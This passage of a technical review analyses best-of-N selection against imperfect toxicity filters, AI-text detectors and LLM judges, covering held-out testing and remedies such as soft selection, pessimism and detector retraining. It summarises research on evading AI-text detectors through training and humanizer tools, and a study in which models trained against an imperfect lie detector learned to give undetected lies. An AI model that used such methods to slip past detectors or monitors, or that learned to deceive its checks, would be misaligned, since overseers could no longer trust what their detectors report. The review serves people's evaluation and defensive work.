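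The least related judges in the study by Hossain and colleagues were the leading models and much smaller open ones, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07. A held-out judge this weakly related to the one used for selection would make a transfer test more informative. In the worked example, the correlation between the two detectors' errors is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. If the true gain stayed at 0.71 and the total error did not change, an error correlation of 0.56 would produce a held-out gain of 1.30, while one of 0.07 would produce 0.78, much closer to the true gain. This is only an illustration, because the measured correlations are for right-or-wrong choices across many questions, not scores for candidates for one prompt.

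### Fresh scores from the same judge

A language model used as a judge can give the same text a different score each time, so best-of-N favours candidates that got a lucky score. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows how to remove this effect by using separate scores for selection and evaluation.

With three scores per candidate, for example, the program picks a winner by the average of two scores and evaluates it with the third. It does this three times, using a different score for evaluation each time, and averages the three results. If the scores are independent and the judge does not change between calls, this average is an unbiased estimate of the judge's expected score for the selected text.

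The estimate applies to selection with two scores per candidate. Shah and Li prove that, without further assumptions, no method can use the same three scores to give an unbiased estimate for selection with all three. Scoring the winner once more gives an unbiased estimate. With 16 candidates and three scores each, selection takes 48 judge calls, and the new score takes one more.

One simulation had eight candidates with eight noisy scores each, and selection used a single score. The true scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. Reusing the scores that had been used for selection gave a typical error of 0.83, while holding scores out reduced the error to 0.14.

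**Rescoring removes only the random part of the judge's error.** In the worked example, suppose that 0.1 of the selecting detector's private variance of 0.4 is fresh noise on each call and the other 0.3 is a fixed mistake about the text. At N = 16, the winner's gain then depends on who measures it:

| Measurement | Gain |
|---|---|
| The score used for selection | 1.77 |
| A fresh score from the same judge | 1.59 |
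| The held-out detector | 1.06 |
| True value | 0.71 |

For a toxicity filter or AI-text detector whose scores are fixed, the fresh score would also be 1.77.

The errors of repeated calls to a judge may not be independent either. In another simulation, with true scores between 0 and 1, a correlation of 0.4 between these errors made the estimate 0.14 too high. All of Shah and Li's experiments use simulated scores, so they do not show how well real judges meet the assumptions.

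### What a sound transfer test needs

The basic test compares the winner with a random candidate from the same pool, using a detector that had no influence on the choice:

1. Fix the prompts, the reference model, the temperature, N and the selecting detector before looking at any held-out scores.
2. Choose a held-out detector with different training data and a different base model, and check that it can recognise the target property in this kind of text.
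3. Generate the candidates, then record both detectors' scores for all of them, not only for the winners.
4. Compute the correlation within each prompt and the gain at several values of N.
5. Have people label a sample of winners and random candidates without knowing which is which or how either detector scored them.

If someone tries several values of N and keeps the one with the best held-out score, they have used the held-out detector for selection. They then need another detector, or a new set of labels, for an unbiased test.

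With scores for all the candidates, one can compare the actual held-out gain with the formula's prediction. In the normal model, the held-out gain is a constant share of the selecting gain, as it nearly was for the T5 reward models. If that share falls as N grows, the highest scores contain more private error than the overall correlation suggests. A constant share suggests that this isn't happening, but it doesn't show how much error the detectors share.

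Only the labels can distinguish shared error from true value. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate judges' accuracy and find their common mistakes. The labels should include winners at the largest N used, because a random sample may miss errors that occur only among the top scores. Reddy M and Karmakar drew only 32 ordinary samples per problem, yet on 13% of the coding problems they could use, they found a program that the judge scored at least 0.8 but that passed at most 20% of its tests.

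Using more prompts makes the test more precise. Suppose selection reduces the true toxicity rate from 40% to 30%. With one labelled winner and one labelled random candidate for each of 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points if the labels are independent, so the test could easily miss the improvement. With 400 prompts, the standard error is about 3 points.

Extra judges or repeated scores do not replace extra prompts. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges vote on each response pair in sets of 100 pairs from one part of a benchmark. The result was statistically significant in 79% of the sets when they treated every vote as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

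*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports a small test of this kind, though it improved a system's prompt instead of using best-of-N. One author labelled 48 examples without seeing the judge's decisions. A judge from another company agreed with those labels on 91% of decisions about relevance and 80% of decisions about factual support, at least as often as the original judge did. On 12 held-out tasks, the gain was 0.129 under the new judge and 0.069 under the original. This is good evidence that the gain was not due to a bias peculiar to one company's models. But the labels tested the judges, not the gain itself, and 12 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

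For machine authorship no labels are necessary, and a transfer test with a second AI-text detector measures only how widely the evasion works.

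## What experiments show for toxicity filters and AI-text detectors

Researchers have tested toxicity filters with separate classifiers and human readers since 2021. No published experiment appears to have used an AI-text detector as the best-of-N reward, varied N, and scored the selected texts with held-out detectors. Most evidence on these detectors comes from experiments that change the model that writes the text.

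### The 2021 toxicity experiment

The closest early test is by Welbl and colleagues, whose filter drew up to four continuations and used a BERT classifier to select one. They ran it 25 times on each prompt in RealToxicityPrompts and recorded how often at least one of the 25 results scored above 0.5 on Perspective, the held-out classifier. They also trained models after removing documents with high Perspective scores from the training data. The strictest version of this data filtering kept 22% of the documents.

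| System | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 44% | 87% |
| Best of up to four | 5% | 31% |
| Strictest training-data filter | 17% | 41% |
| Both | 1% | 8% |

These figures describe the worst of 25 results, so the rates for single texts are much lower. If all toxic prompts were equally difficult, 87% would correspond to 7.8% of single texts and 31% to 1.5%. On the same assumption, a perfect filter choosing from four draws would have returned a toxic text about once in 27,000 times. The actual rate was much higher, so either BERT passed texts that Perspective flagged, or some prompts were so difficult that all four candidates were toxic. The averages cannot separate these two causes, but the later Llama Guard experiment did.

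Average human toxicity ratings also fell, broadly in line with average Perspective scores across the systems. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per system on whether it added to the prompt's toxicity. None of the methods changed how comprehensible, grammatical or consistent the text was by more than 4%. The raters agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the unfiltered model's texts (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

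After the strongest interventions, most of the texts that Perspective still scored as very likely toxic were false alarms. Bayes' rule implies this when toxic texts are rare. Suppose a held-out classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of texts are toxic, 83% of the flags are correct. If selection cuts toxicity to 0.2%, only 15% are correct. Toxicity has then fallen by a factor of 25, but the share of texts flagged has fallen by a factor of less than five, so the held-out score understates the improvement. Lowering the score further mostly removes harmless texts.

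Those harmless texts may be concentrated on particular subjects. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Filtering the training data also made models worse at predicting text about women actors than text about men, and worse on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-aligned English.

These losses of coverage came from the training-data filters. Best-of-4 had only a small effect on loss per token, but that doesn't rule out that it also suppressed particular subjects.

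In a smaller test with tweets as prompts, scores from Perspective, a held-out classifier, differed between dialects more than human ratings did. Perspective classified at least one of 25 texts from the unfiltered model as toxic for 72% of prompts in African-American English and 59% of those in White-aligned English. Human raters gave almost equal average toxicity scores, 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. There were only 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

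### Rejecting injuries in stories

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested a filter for a narrower property, injury to a character, and used human labels as a stronger check. A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a classifier rejected the sentence if its estimated probability of injury was above about 0.2%, a very strict threshold. The system kept drawing sentences until one passed, so this was resampling to a threshold, not best-of-N.

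People labelled 100,033 test continuations and found injuries in 2,447. Each of four versions of the classifier missed two or three of these. The final version let through two injurious texts and about 74,000 harmless ones, so about 1 in 37,000 of the texts it let through was injurious. With so few misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be three times as high.

At the strict threshold, the classifiers also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. Even so, people judged the filtered text almost as good as the unfiltered text, preferring it in 49.2% to 49.6% of comparisons, where 50% means equal quality. During use, the filter rejected 50% to 60% of the candidates, so a passing sentence took 2 to 2.5 draws on average. It rejected only about 25% of random snippets. Difficult prompts probably explain some of the difference, because they account for more of the draws.

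This is good evidence that selection can produce real improvement when the property is concrete and acceptable texts are common. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their success to the strict threshold, but note that it might reduce quality more in open-ended writing.

People could still deliberately find rare texts that the classifier wrongly passed. Contractors using software assistance took an average of 13 minutes to write an injurious text that fooled the first classifier, and 26 minutes after the researchers trained it on earlier failures. The number of misses on ordinary test data hardly changed, because random samples contain too few such failures to reveal the difference. Best-of-N with a large N could still favour these failures.

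Texts written to fool the final version of the classifier also fooled the earlier versions almost as often. All four versions shared a base model and most of their training data, so a second version used as a check would have missed many of the same errors.

### Newer filters and their judges

A recent filter works token by token instead of on whole texts. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict whether an unfinished answer would end safely. At each step, the program draws several candidate tokens and accepts the first whose predicted chance of a safe ending is high enough. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the highest predicted chance.

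The share of answers judged harmless rose from 84% to 93.5% on one set of prompts, from 76% to 93.5% on a second and from 86% to 92.5% on a third. But the same Llama model judged the answers and labelled the classifier's training data, so the evaluation cannot detect harms that Llama misses.

Einbinder and colleagues also added random noise to the classifier's predictions. Even with noise twice as large as the predictions' normal variation, at least 87.5% of answers were judged harmless on every set. This experiment tests the effect of random errors, but not of errors that the classifier shares with its judge.

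Other studies have measured toxicity with more than one classifier. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) guided each word choice with a learned toxicity score, and found the same relative results with Perspective and with an open classifier. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) trained models with one toxicity classifier as the reward, then scored them with that classifier and three others. On all four classifiers, the best training methods produced far lower toxicity than standard reinforcement learning, often about a tenth as much.

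Agreement among four classifiers is better evidence than a single score, but two of the four were trained on the same Jigsaw dataset of toxic comments. Neither additional check used human readers.

### The missing experiment for AI-text detectors

Jakesch and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a best-of-N test of AI-text detectors, but they selected profiles to convince human readers rather than to evade a detector, and they did not measure how the effect grew with N.

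The normal model gives a rough idea of what such an experiment might find, and of what it would have to measure. Take a hypothetical detector with an AUROC of 0.84, and suppose that its scores for human texts and machine texts both follow bell curves with the same spread. The effect of best-of-4 then depends on how much of the variation among machine texts occurs between candidates for the same prompt:

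| Share of variation within prompts | AUROC for single texts | AUROC after best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.78 |

This share can't be determined from a published AUROC, so the AUROC alone can't be used to predict the effect of selection. The calculation also doesn't cover held-out detectors, which would additionally require the correlation, within prompts, between their scores and those of the classifier used for selection.

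### Training a model against a detector

Training against a detector may be a stronger form of optimisation than best-of-N sampling, because it changes the reference model itself. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) generated pairs of texts with Llama-2-7B and labelled the text that a detector scored as more human in each pair as preferred. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to make the preferred texts more likely. Each preferred text was the winner of a best-of-2 selection, but training on thousands of pairs affected everything the model wrote afterwards.

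They repeated this with six open detectors. Two were RoBERTa classifiers from OpenAI. Log probability and log rank measure how predictable the words are to a language model, while DetectGPT and DetectLLM measure how that predictability changes when someone slightly rewords the text. The last two columns show how far AUROC fell on the five detectors that took no part in the training:

| Detector used in training | Its own AUROC | Average fall on the other five | Largest fall among the other five |
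|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.84 → 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.23 (RoBERTa-base) |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.78 → 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.16 (RoBERTa-large) |
| Log probability | 0.69 → 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.33 (log rank) |
| Log rank | 0.75 → 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.31 (RoBERTa-base) |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 → 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.28 (DetectLLM) |
| DetectLLM | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.26 (DetectGPT) |

Evasion transferred mainly between detectors that work in similar ways. Training against RoBERTa-large left DetectGPT's AUROC at 0.81. Training against DetectLLM made the text easier for RoBERTa-large to detect, raising its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.89. Log rank was an exception: training against it lowered the AUROC of both RoBERTa detectors more than that of log rank itself.

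Nicks and colleagues conclude that evasion transfers best from detectors that are hard to optimise against. The evidence is thin because it comes from only a few detectors, with DetectGPT left out as an outlier, and the result depends on how transfer is measured. On average, the other detectors' performance fell slightly more after optimisation against log probability, the easiest of the six detectors to beat, than after optimisation against RoBERTa-large.

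Results for the commercial detectors of 2023 were just as uneven. Training against RoBERTa-large lowered Originality.ai's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.69 and Winston AI's from 0.53 to 0.46, while GPTZero's and Sapling's rose slightly. The paper's text reports an average fall of 0.15 across commercial detectors, but the average fall for these four is about 0.08. GPTZero and Winston AI were close to guessing before the training, so they had little accuracy to lose.

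That low starting point probably reflects the text as much as the detectors. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested detectors on text from eleven models, each with two ways of choosing words. Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 on ChatGPT text and 0.430 on randomly sampled text from MPT, an older open model. This gap of 0.57 was three times the drop caused by the most effective attack on Binoculars. A detector's AUROC on text from a trained model is therefore informative only when compared with its AUROC on text from the same model before training.

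AUROC can also understate the practical loss. In a test on creative writing with another model, Zephyr, training lowered Originality.ai's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.85, but the share of machine texts it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 89% to 32%. A second round of training lowered them to 0.71 and 23%.

Moderate training did little harm to the writing. GPT-4 judged the text of a model trained against RoBERTa-large more fluent than the original in 52% of comparisons, although human raters slightly favoured the original. When the researchers let the model move further from its starting point, RoBERTa-large's AUROC fell to 0.28, but GPT-4 preferred the new text only 41% of the time. One model trained against GPTZero reached an AUROC of 0.06 by writing nonsense. That model would have ranked best by detector score alone, and a large N can cause the same overoptimisation.

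Training a language model can make its text harder to detect even when no detector supplies the reward. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) trained models to write in a more human style. The detector Mage caught 99% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate before this training, and fewer than 20% after it.

### Why evasion carries over only in part

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* traces much of what detectors respond to back to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistants' texts but only 9.2% of texts from the corresponding raw models, and GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. All of these texts were machine-written, so the difference in flag rates reflects style rather than authorship.

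Part of that difference came from the prompts, because the assistants received theirs in a chat format. When the researchers gave both kinds of model the same plain prompts in a check of three pairs, the gap was still 31 to 90 percentage points.

The researchers then altered the assistants' internal activity while they wrote, without further training, and used Pangram to choose among several versions of the change. That choice resembles best-of-N, with versions of the model as the candidates instead of texts. They tested the chosen version of each of 11 models on 500 new prompts:

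| Detector | Role | Average fall in share flagged | Models with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | Chose the version | 61 points | 11 of 11 |
| ImBD | Held out | 30 points | 11 of 11 |
| Binoculars | Held out | 23 points | 9 of 11 |
| RAIDAR | Held out | 12 points | 11 of 11 |

Pangram's detection rate fell the most for nine of the 11 models. This may be partly because it flagged nearly everything at first and so had the most room to fall. But when the researchers used other detectors to choose the version, detection again fell most on the detector used for the choice. In a check on four models, random changes of the same kind lowered detection by at most 9 points, so the effect did not come from disturbing the models in general.

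The altered models wrote somewhat worse. A language-model judge preferred the unaltered models for both fluency and relevance. The unaltered models also won more often in 60 comparisons by human raters, although the raters gave both the same average score for relevance.

These results seem to conflict with the experiments by Nicks and colleagues, where the performance of a held-out detector sometimes fell more than that of the detector used in training. Both can be true, because evasion transfers to another detector only when it changes cues that both detectors use, such as the polished style of AI assistants.

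How far a detector's AUROC falls also depends on how well it separated machine and human texts to begin with. Suppose the two are 2.5 standard deviations apart on the detector used for training and 1 apart on a held-out detector. If training moves the machine texts toward the human texts by 1 standard deviation on the first detector and 0.8 on the second, AUROC falls from 0.96 to 0.86 on the first and from 0.76 to 0.56 on the second. The held-out detector loses twice as much AUROC, although the machine texts moved less on its scale.

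*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) supports the idea that detectors use different cues. The researchers trained a separate detector for every combination of seven language models, four kinds of text and six styles of prompt. The detectors were nearly perfect on text like their training data and much less accurate on other text. The researchers then compared these drops in accuracy with shifts in 80 linguistic features, such as verb tense and pronoun use. Some features correlated strongly with accuracy in particular settings, but none did in all of them. The lack of a universal cue is more convincing than any single correlation, because about four of the 80 features would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance.

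Evasion may also be weaker against a detector that evaluates several texts from the same source together. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) found that its own evasion method reduced detection regardless of the number of texts. But machine and human writing became easier to tell apart as that number grew, because averaging over many texts reveals small differences in style that a single text cannot.

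### When training produces honesty

Training can make a model more honest, but the text it generates is still machine-written. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether training with an imperfect lie detector makes a model more honest or only better at evading the detector. Their data contained 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicted facts given to the model. The detector was a probe of a language model's internal activity.

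The researchers simulated reviewers who like a convincing lie unless the detector exposes it. An undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Lying without being caught therefore still earned the most, and the researchers tested whether training would lead to that strategy.

They compared DPO, which here learned from fixed pairs of answers, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries out its own answers and learns from their rewards. Three of the trained models show the range of outcomes:

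| Training method | Detector's true-positive rate | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to more than 85% of the model's answers once the detector's true-positive rate fell below about 70% to 75%. With DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic true-positive rates. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO gave the model too little feedback to learn which lies the detector misses, because the model never tried out answers of its own.

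Penalizing KL divergence, which keeps the model close to its starting point, also helped. When the detector's true-positive rate was about 70%, a stronger penalty pushed deception towards zero, while a weak one led to answers that were mostly undetected lies. At about 90%, the penalty mattered much less.

The researchers raised the true-positive rate from about 68% to 91% by moving the threshold of the same detector, which also raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. The experiments used one dataset and small models that earlier training had already made fairly honest, so training may turn to evasion at a different point with other data or models.

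Most of the evasive models' lies scored just well enough to pass the detector, and many still looked more suspicious than truthful answers. A stricter threshold would have caught them but also flagged more truthful answers. The reward depended only on whether the detector flagged an answer, so once a lie passed, making it look less suspicious did not increase the reward. Best-of-N with a detector's raw score as the reward instead picks the least suspicious candidate, even when others would also pass.

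### Selection and training compared

Best-of-N selection can fail under the same rewards, but the reference model limits how badly. Suppose a model lies in 10% of its answers and the detector misses lies at random. Best-of-16 returns an undetected lie whenever the 16 candidates include one, because undetected lies earn the most points. With a true-positive rate of 95%, this happens 8% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a single draw. With a rate of 57%, it happens 50% of the time, compared with 4.3%. Both increases are within the 16-fold cap for best-of-16. Training has no such cap, because it can make the model itself lie more often.

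Cundy and Gleave cite an experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, by adding a probe for it to a best-of-N system.

Training a model on a classifier's scores can move the score less than selecting replies with the classifier would. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) drew five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments from a small Gemma model, then used DPO to train it to prefer the reply that a toxicity classifier scored lowest over the one it scored highest. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11%. If every prompt had a 23% rate, returning the best of five would have left fewer than 0.1% toxic, though difficult prompts would make the real figure higher. The trained model needs only one draw per reply, but it achieved only part of the reduction that direct selection would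 give.

The same classifier chose the training examples and scored the final replies, so the 11% is not a held-out result. In two other versions, probes chose the examples, and 14% and 15% of replies were toxic. With only 100 test prompts, the differences from 11% are within sampling error.

Wehner and Fritz also tested whether probes not used in training could detect toxic replies. Their AUROC was 0.87 after training with the text classifier, 0.94 after training with one probe and 0.99 after training with ten. Newly trained probes scored 0.77, 0.93 and 0.99 in the same three cases. Training against probes therefore did not hide toxicity from other probes, contrary to the usual fear. The experiment used one small model and one random seed, and the researchers describe the results as noisy.

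## Ways to limit evasion under selection

Best-of-N returns a false pass when the candidates include one and selection picks it. A remedy can make false passes rarer among the candidates, or it can weaken the preference for high scores so that selection raises the share of false passes by less.

### Softer selection

Ordinary best-of-N always returns the top-scoring candidate. Soft best-of-n draws one of the n candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores. If candidate i has score s<sub>i</sub>, its chance is

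$$P(i)=\frac{e^{s_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\lambda}}$$

A λ close to zero gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very large λ gives the same result as a single draw. With four candidates, the chances are:

| Score | Best-of-4 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 98.2% | 65.7% | 34.0% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 1.8% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| 0.5 | 0% | under 0.1% | 8.9% | 22.8% |
| 0.1 | 0% | practically 0 | 1.2% | 15.3% |

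Suppose the candidate that scored 0.9 is a false pass and the other three are good. At λ = 0.2, soft selection returns it 66% of the time instead of always. But if that candidate is the best of the four, soft selection discards it 34% of the time.

Soft selection depends on the gaps between scores, whereas best-of-N uses only their order. Soft selection therefore helps when a false pass outscores the other texts by a small margin. Suppose one text in 1,000 is a false pass that scores 1, while every other text scores 0.9. Best-of-1,000 returns a false pass 63% of the time. Soft selection with λ = 0.2 returns one less than 0.2% of the time, however many candidates there are. If the other texts all score 0, soft selection's rate rises towards 13% as the number of candidates grows.

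With scores between 0 and 1, soft selection can make a text at most e<sup>1/λ</sup> times as likely, or 148 times at λ = 0.2. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove a matching limit on the total shift:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le\ln\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-1/\lambda}}$$

This limit levels off at 1/λ nats, while the bound for best-of-N keeps growing.

Because the gaps between scores matter, λ has to suit the scale of the detector's scores. If the score is the log-odds that a person wrote the text, λ = 1 weights each candidate by those odds. Soft best-of-n is then the resampling procedure that Deng and colleagues used.

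As n grows, the output of soft best-of-n approaches the exponentially weighted distribution

$$p_\lambda(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{s(y)/\lambda}}{\sum_z p(z)\,e^{s(z)/\lambda}}$$

No other distribution with the same KL divergence from the reference model has a higher average score. For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/n:

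$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\lambda\,\|\,p_{n,\lambda})\le\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)$$

Here p<sub>n,λ</sub> is the distribution with n candidates, and sinh x is (e<sup>x</sup> − e<sup>−x</sup>)/2. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 nats takes 28 candidates at λ = 1, about 3,700 at λ = 0.2 and about 550,000 at λ = 0.1. Harder selection (smaller λ) takes more candidates because the sample has to include the rare top-scoring texts.

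The paper also argues that the 1/n rate cannot be improved, but a small example contradicts this. For two equally likely outputs with scores 0 and 1, and λ = 1, the KL divergence is 0.0066 nats with four candidates and 0.0015 with eight. It falls about fourfold because doubling n roughly halves the error in the probabilities. Whatever the rate, soft selection approaches a distribution weighted by the detector's scores, so a text that the detector overrates gets too much probability.

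Aminian and colleagues conclude that ordinary best-of-N is preferable when the score has no error, and that some softening can help when the score has error. In a small experiment on safety prompts, a language model judged the selected answers. When the weak reward model Beaver was used to select them, quality fell at large N, and softening reduced the decline.

Khalaf and colleagues ran a more controlled test on 60,000 answers to one prompt, in which they made the score misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, a well-chosen softness gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. Finding the right softness and finding the turning point in N both require trusted labels.

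### Pessimism and coverage

An exponential weight can still heavily favour an extreme score. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) worked out how well any method could do with an imperfect score, then developed a rule that favours extreme scores less.

The answer depends on coverage, meaning how readily the reference model writes the texts one would like to return. Let p*(y) be the ideal distribution over those texts. The coverage coefficient is

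$$C=\sum_y p^*(y)\,\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

If good texts make up 1% of the reference model's output and p* keeps their relative probabilities, then C is 100. A lower C means better coverage.

Coverage matters because a detector's average error can hide a much larger error on the texts that count. Suppose its root-mean-square error ε is 0.02 over all outputs. The error could be as large as 0.2 on the good 1% and zero everywhere else, since 0.2² × 1% = 0.02². Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method there are cases in which the true value falls short of the ideal by at least

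$$\tfrac14\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$$

which is 0.05 in this example. More samples cannot remove that shortfall.

Best-of-N has a further problem. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with values between 0 and 1, its shortfall is at most

$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt N$$

As N grows, the first term falls because the candidates are more likely to include good texts, but the second rises because they are also more likely to include overrated ones. Even at the best N, the worst-case shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε<sup>2/3</sup>. Cutting the detector's error by a factor of 1,000 would therefore cut the shortfall by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for the best possible method. Best-of-N nearly matches that method if p* makes no text much more likely than the reference model does, but it still needs a well-chosen N.

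The pessimistic method uses the same weights that Wachi and colleagues apply to texts that pass a safety filter. The weights are zero up to a cutoff score and then rise linearly, with a smaller slope for larger β. The program considers the candidates in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted.

For the four candidates above, β = 0.2 puts the cutoff at 0.43 and gives them selection chances of 58%, 33%, 8% and 0%. This is close to soft selection with λ = 0.2, but the methods differ far more on rare, extreme scores. The linear weight can make a text at most 1 + 1/β = 6 times as likely, compared with 148 times for soft selection's exponential weight. With many candidates, if one text in 1,000 is a false pass that scores 1 and the rest score 0, the pessimistic method returns a false pass about 0.6% of the time, compared with 13% for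 soft selection.

For a fixed β, the method's guarantee does not get worse as N grows. Actual performance may still decline, but not below the guaranteed level.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems in mathematics, with the small language model Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with single answers, for four reward models in order of size:

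| Reward model | Pessimism | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | +0.9 | −5.6 |
| Gemma-RM | +5.6 | +4.1 |
| Llama-RM | +12.0 | +12.1 |
| Armo-RM | +12.4 | +13.1 |

Pessimism prevented the harm from the weakest reward model but brought no improvement with the two strongest. The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because the researchers used the best β they found but left N at 8,192. With OASST, best-of-N improved accuracy at smaller N before it did harm.

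*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the degree of pessimism for each prompt. It selects aggressively when few candidates score near the maximum and more cautiously when many do. The paper reports better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. However, the adjustment uses only the scores, so it cannot distinguish good texts from false passes when many candidates score near the maximum.

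### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar texts

Pessimistic weights treat two texts with the same score alike, even if the reward model has good grounds for one score and none for the other. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to tell them apart. Their method, which they call caution, assumes that a reward model is least reliable on unusual texts:

1. Sample ordinary answers from the reference model.
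2. Record how the first ten layers of the reward model represent each answer internally.
3. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce those representations.
4. For each new candidate, subtract a multiple of the predictor's error from the reward score, then choose the highest result.

The predictor does well on text like its training data and badly on other text, so a large error marks a candidate as unfamiliar. The researchers used answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with OASST as the reward model, and trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems. Each entry below gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

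| Benchmark | Reward score alone | Reward score with caution | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution's accuracy was 9.6 percentage points higher than ordinary best-of-N's at N = 512, and 3.3 points higher when each method used its best N. Yu and colleagues highlight a 15.5% gain, but this is a relative figure comparing caution at its best N with best-of-N at N = 512. They also describe caution's accuracy as rising steadily with N, although it fell from 82.6% at its best N to 81.1% at N = 512.

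On the two harder benchmarks, caution limited the damage, but choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward score worked best.

Part of the gain came from formatting. The GSM8K prompt required the final answer in a set format, and the reward model often gave higher scores to long answers that did not follow it. In one example, it ranked a wrong, badly formatted answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved that answer to 996th. The accuracy figures therefore overstate how well caution detects faulty reasoning.

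The more elaborate predictors had about half the prediction error of the simple ones, but their final accuracy was one to four points lower. Yu and colleagues suggest that an elaborate predictor also reproduces unfamiliar texts well, which hides the signal that they are unfamiliar. On GSM8K, caution held up better at large N than soft best-of-n or the method of Huang and colleagues, and combining it with either did not clearly improve on caution alone.

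Yu and colleagues did not test toxicity filters or AI-text detectors. Caution should help with a toxicity filter if the toxic text that the filter wrongly passes looks unusual. It would do little to stop insults in everyday wording, and it might penalise harmless text in a dialect that the reference model rarely writes. With an AI-text detector, caution would favour the model's most typical writing, which is probably the easiest to detect.

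### Retraining the detector

Retraining aims to correct the detector's mistakes. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, tried this at Pangram Labs, which makes the Pangram detector. They studied 19 tools that reword text, most of them "humanizers" sold as a way to get AI writing past detectors, and trained a detector with examples from the most fluent ones. They also reworded human documents and kept the label "human", so that the detector would learn to ignore the rewording.

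These examples made up less than 1% of the training data, though the researchers repeated each one 18 times. They compared the result with a similar detector trained without them:

| Measure | Without reworded text | With reworded text |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded AI text caught at 5% false positives | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Reworded AI text caught at the default threshold | 73.1% | 97.5% |
| Human text flagged at the default threshold | 0.3% | 3.4% |

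The 24-point gain at the default threshold is misleading because the new detector also flagged 12 times as many human texts. At equal false-positive rates, the gain was 2.5 points. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found a similar threshold effect. Heavy rewriting moved many AI texts into the uncertain region around the threshold, so the share detected no longer tracked AUROC, which stayed at 0.857 or higher for every detector on one of the two datasets.

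Retraining reduced the share of reworded AI texts that passed the detector, at a 5% false positive rate, from 4.3% to 1.7%. If every prompt had these pass rates, best-of-16 would find a passing text 25% of the time after retraining instead of 50%, but best-of-256 would still find one about 99% of the time.

It is less clear whether the gain holds for new kinds of modification. Masrour and colleagues describe their detector as robust to tools it never saw, but their main result combines familiar and unfamiliar tools in one figure. The gains were small on two attacks from the public benchmark RAID, from 91.6% to 93.0% for paraphrasing and from 96.2% to 97.0% for swapped synonyms. The training set also included some RAID data.

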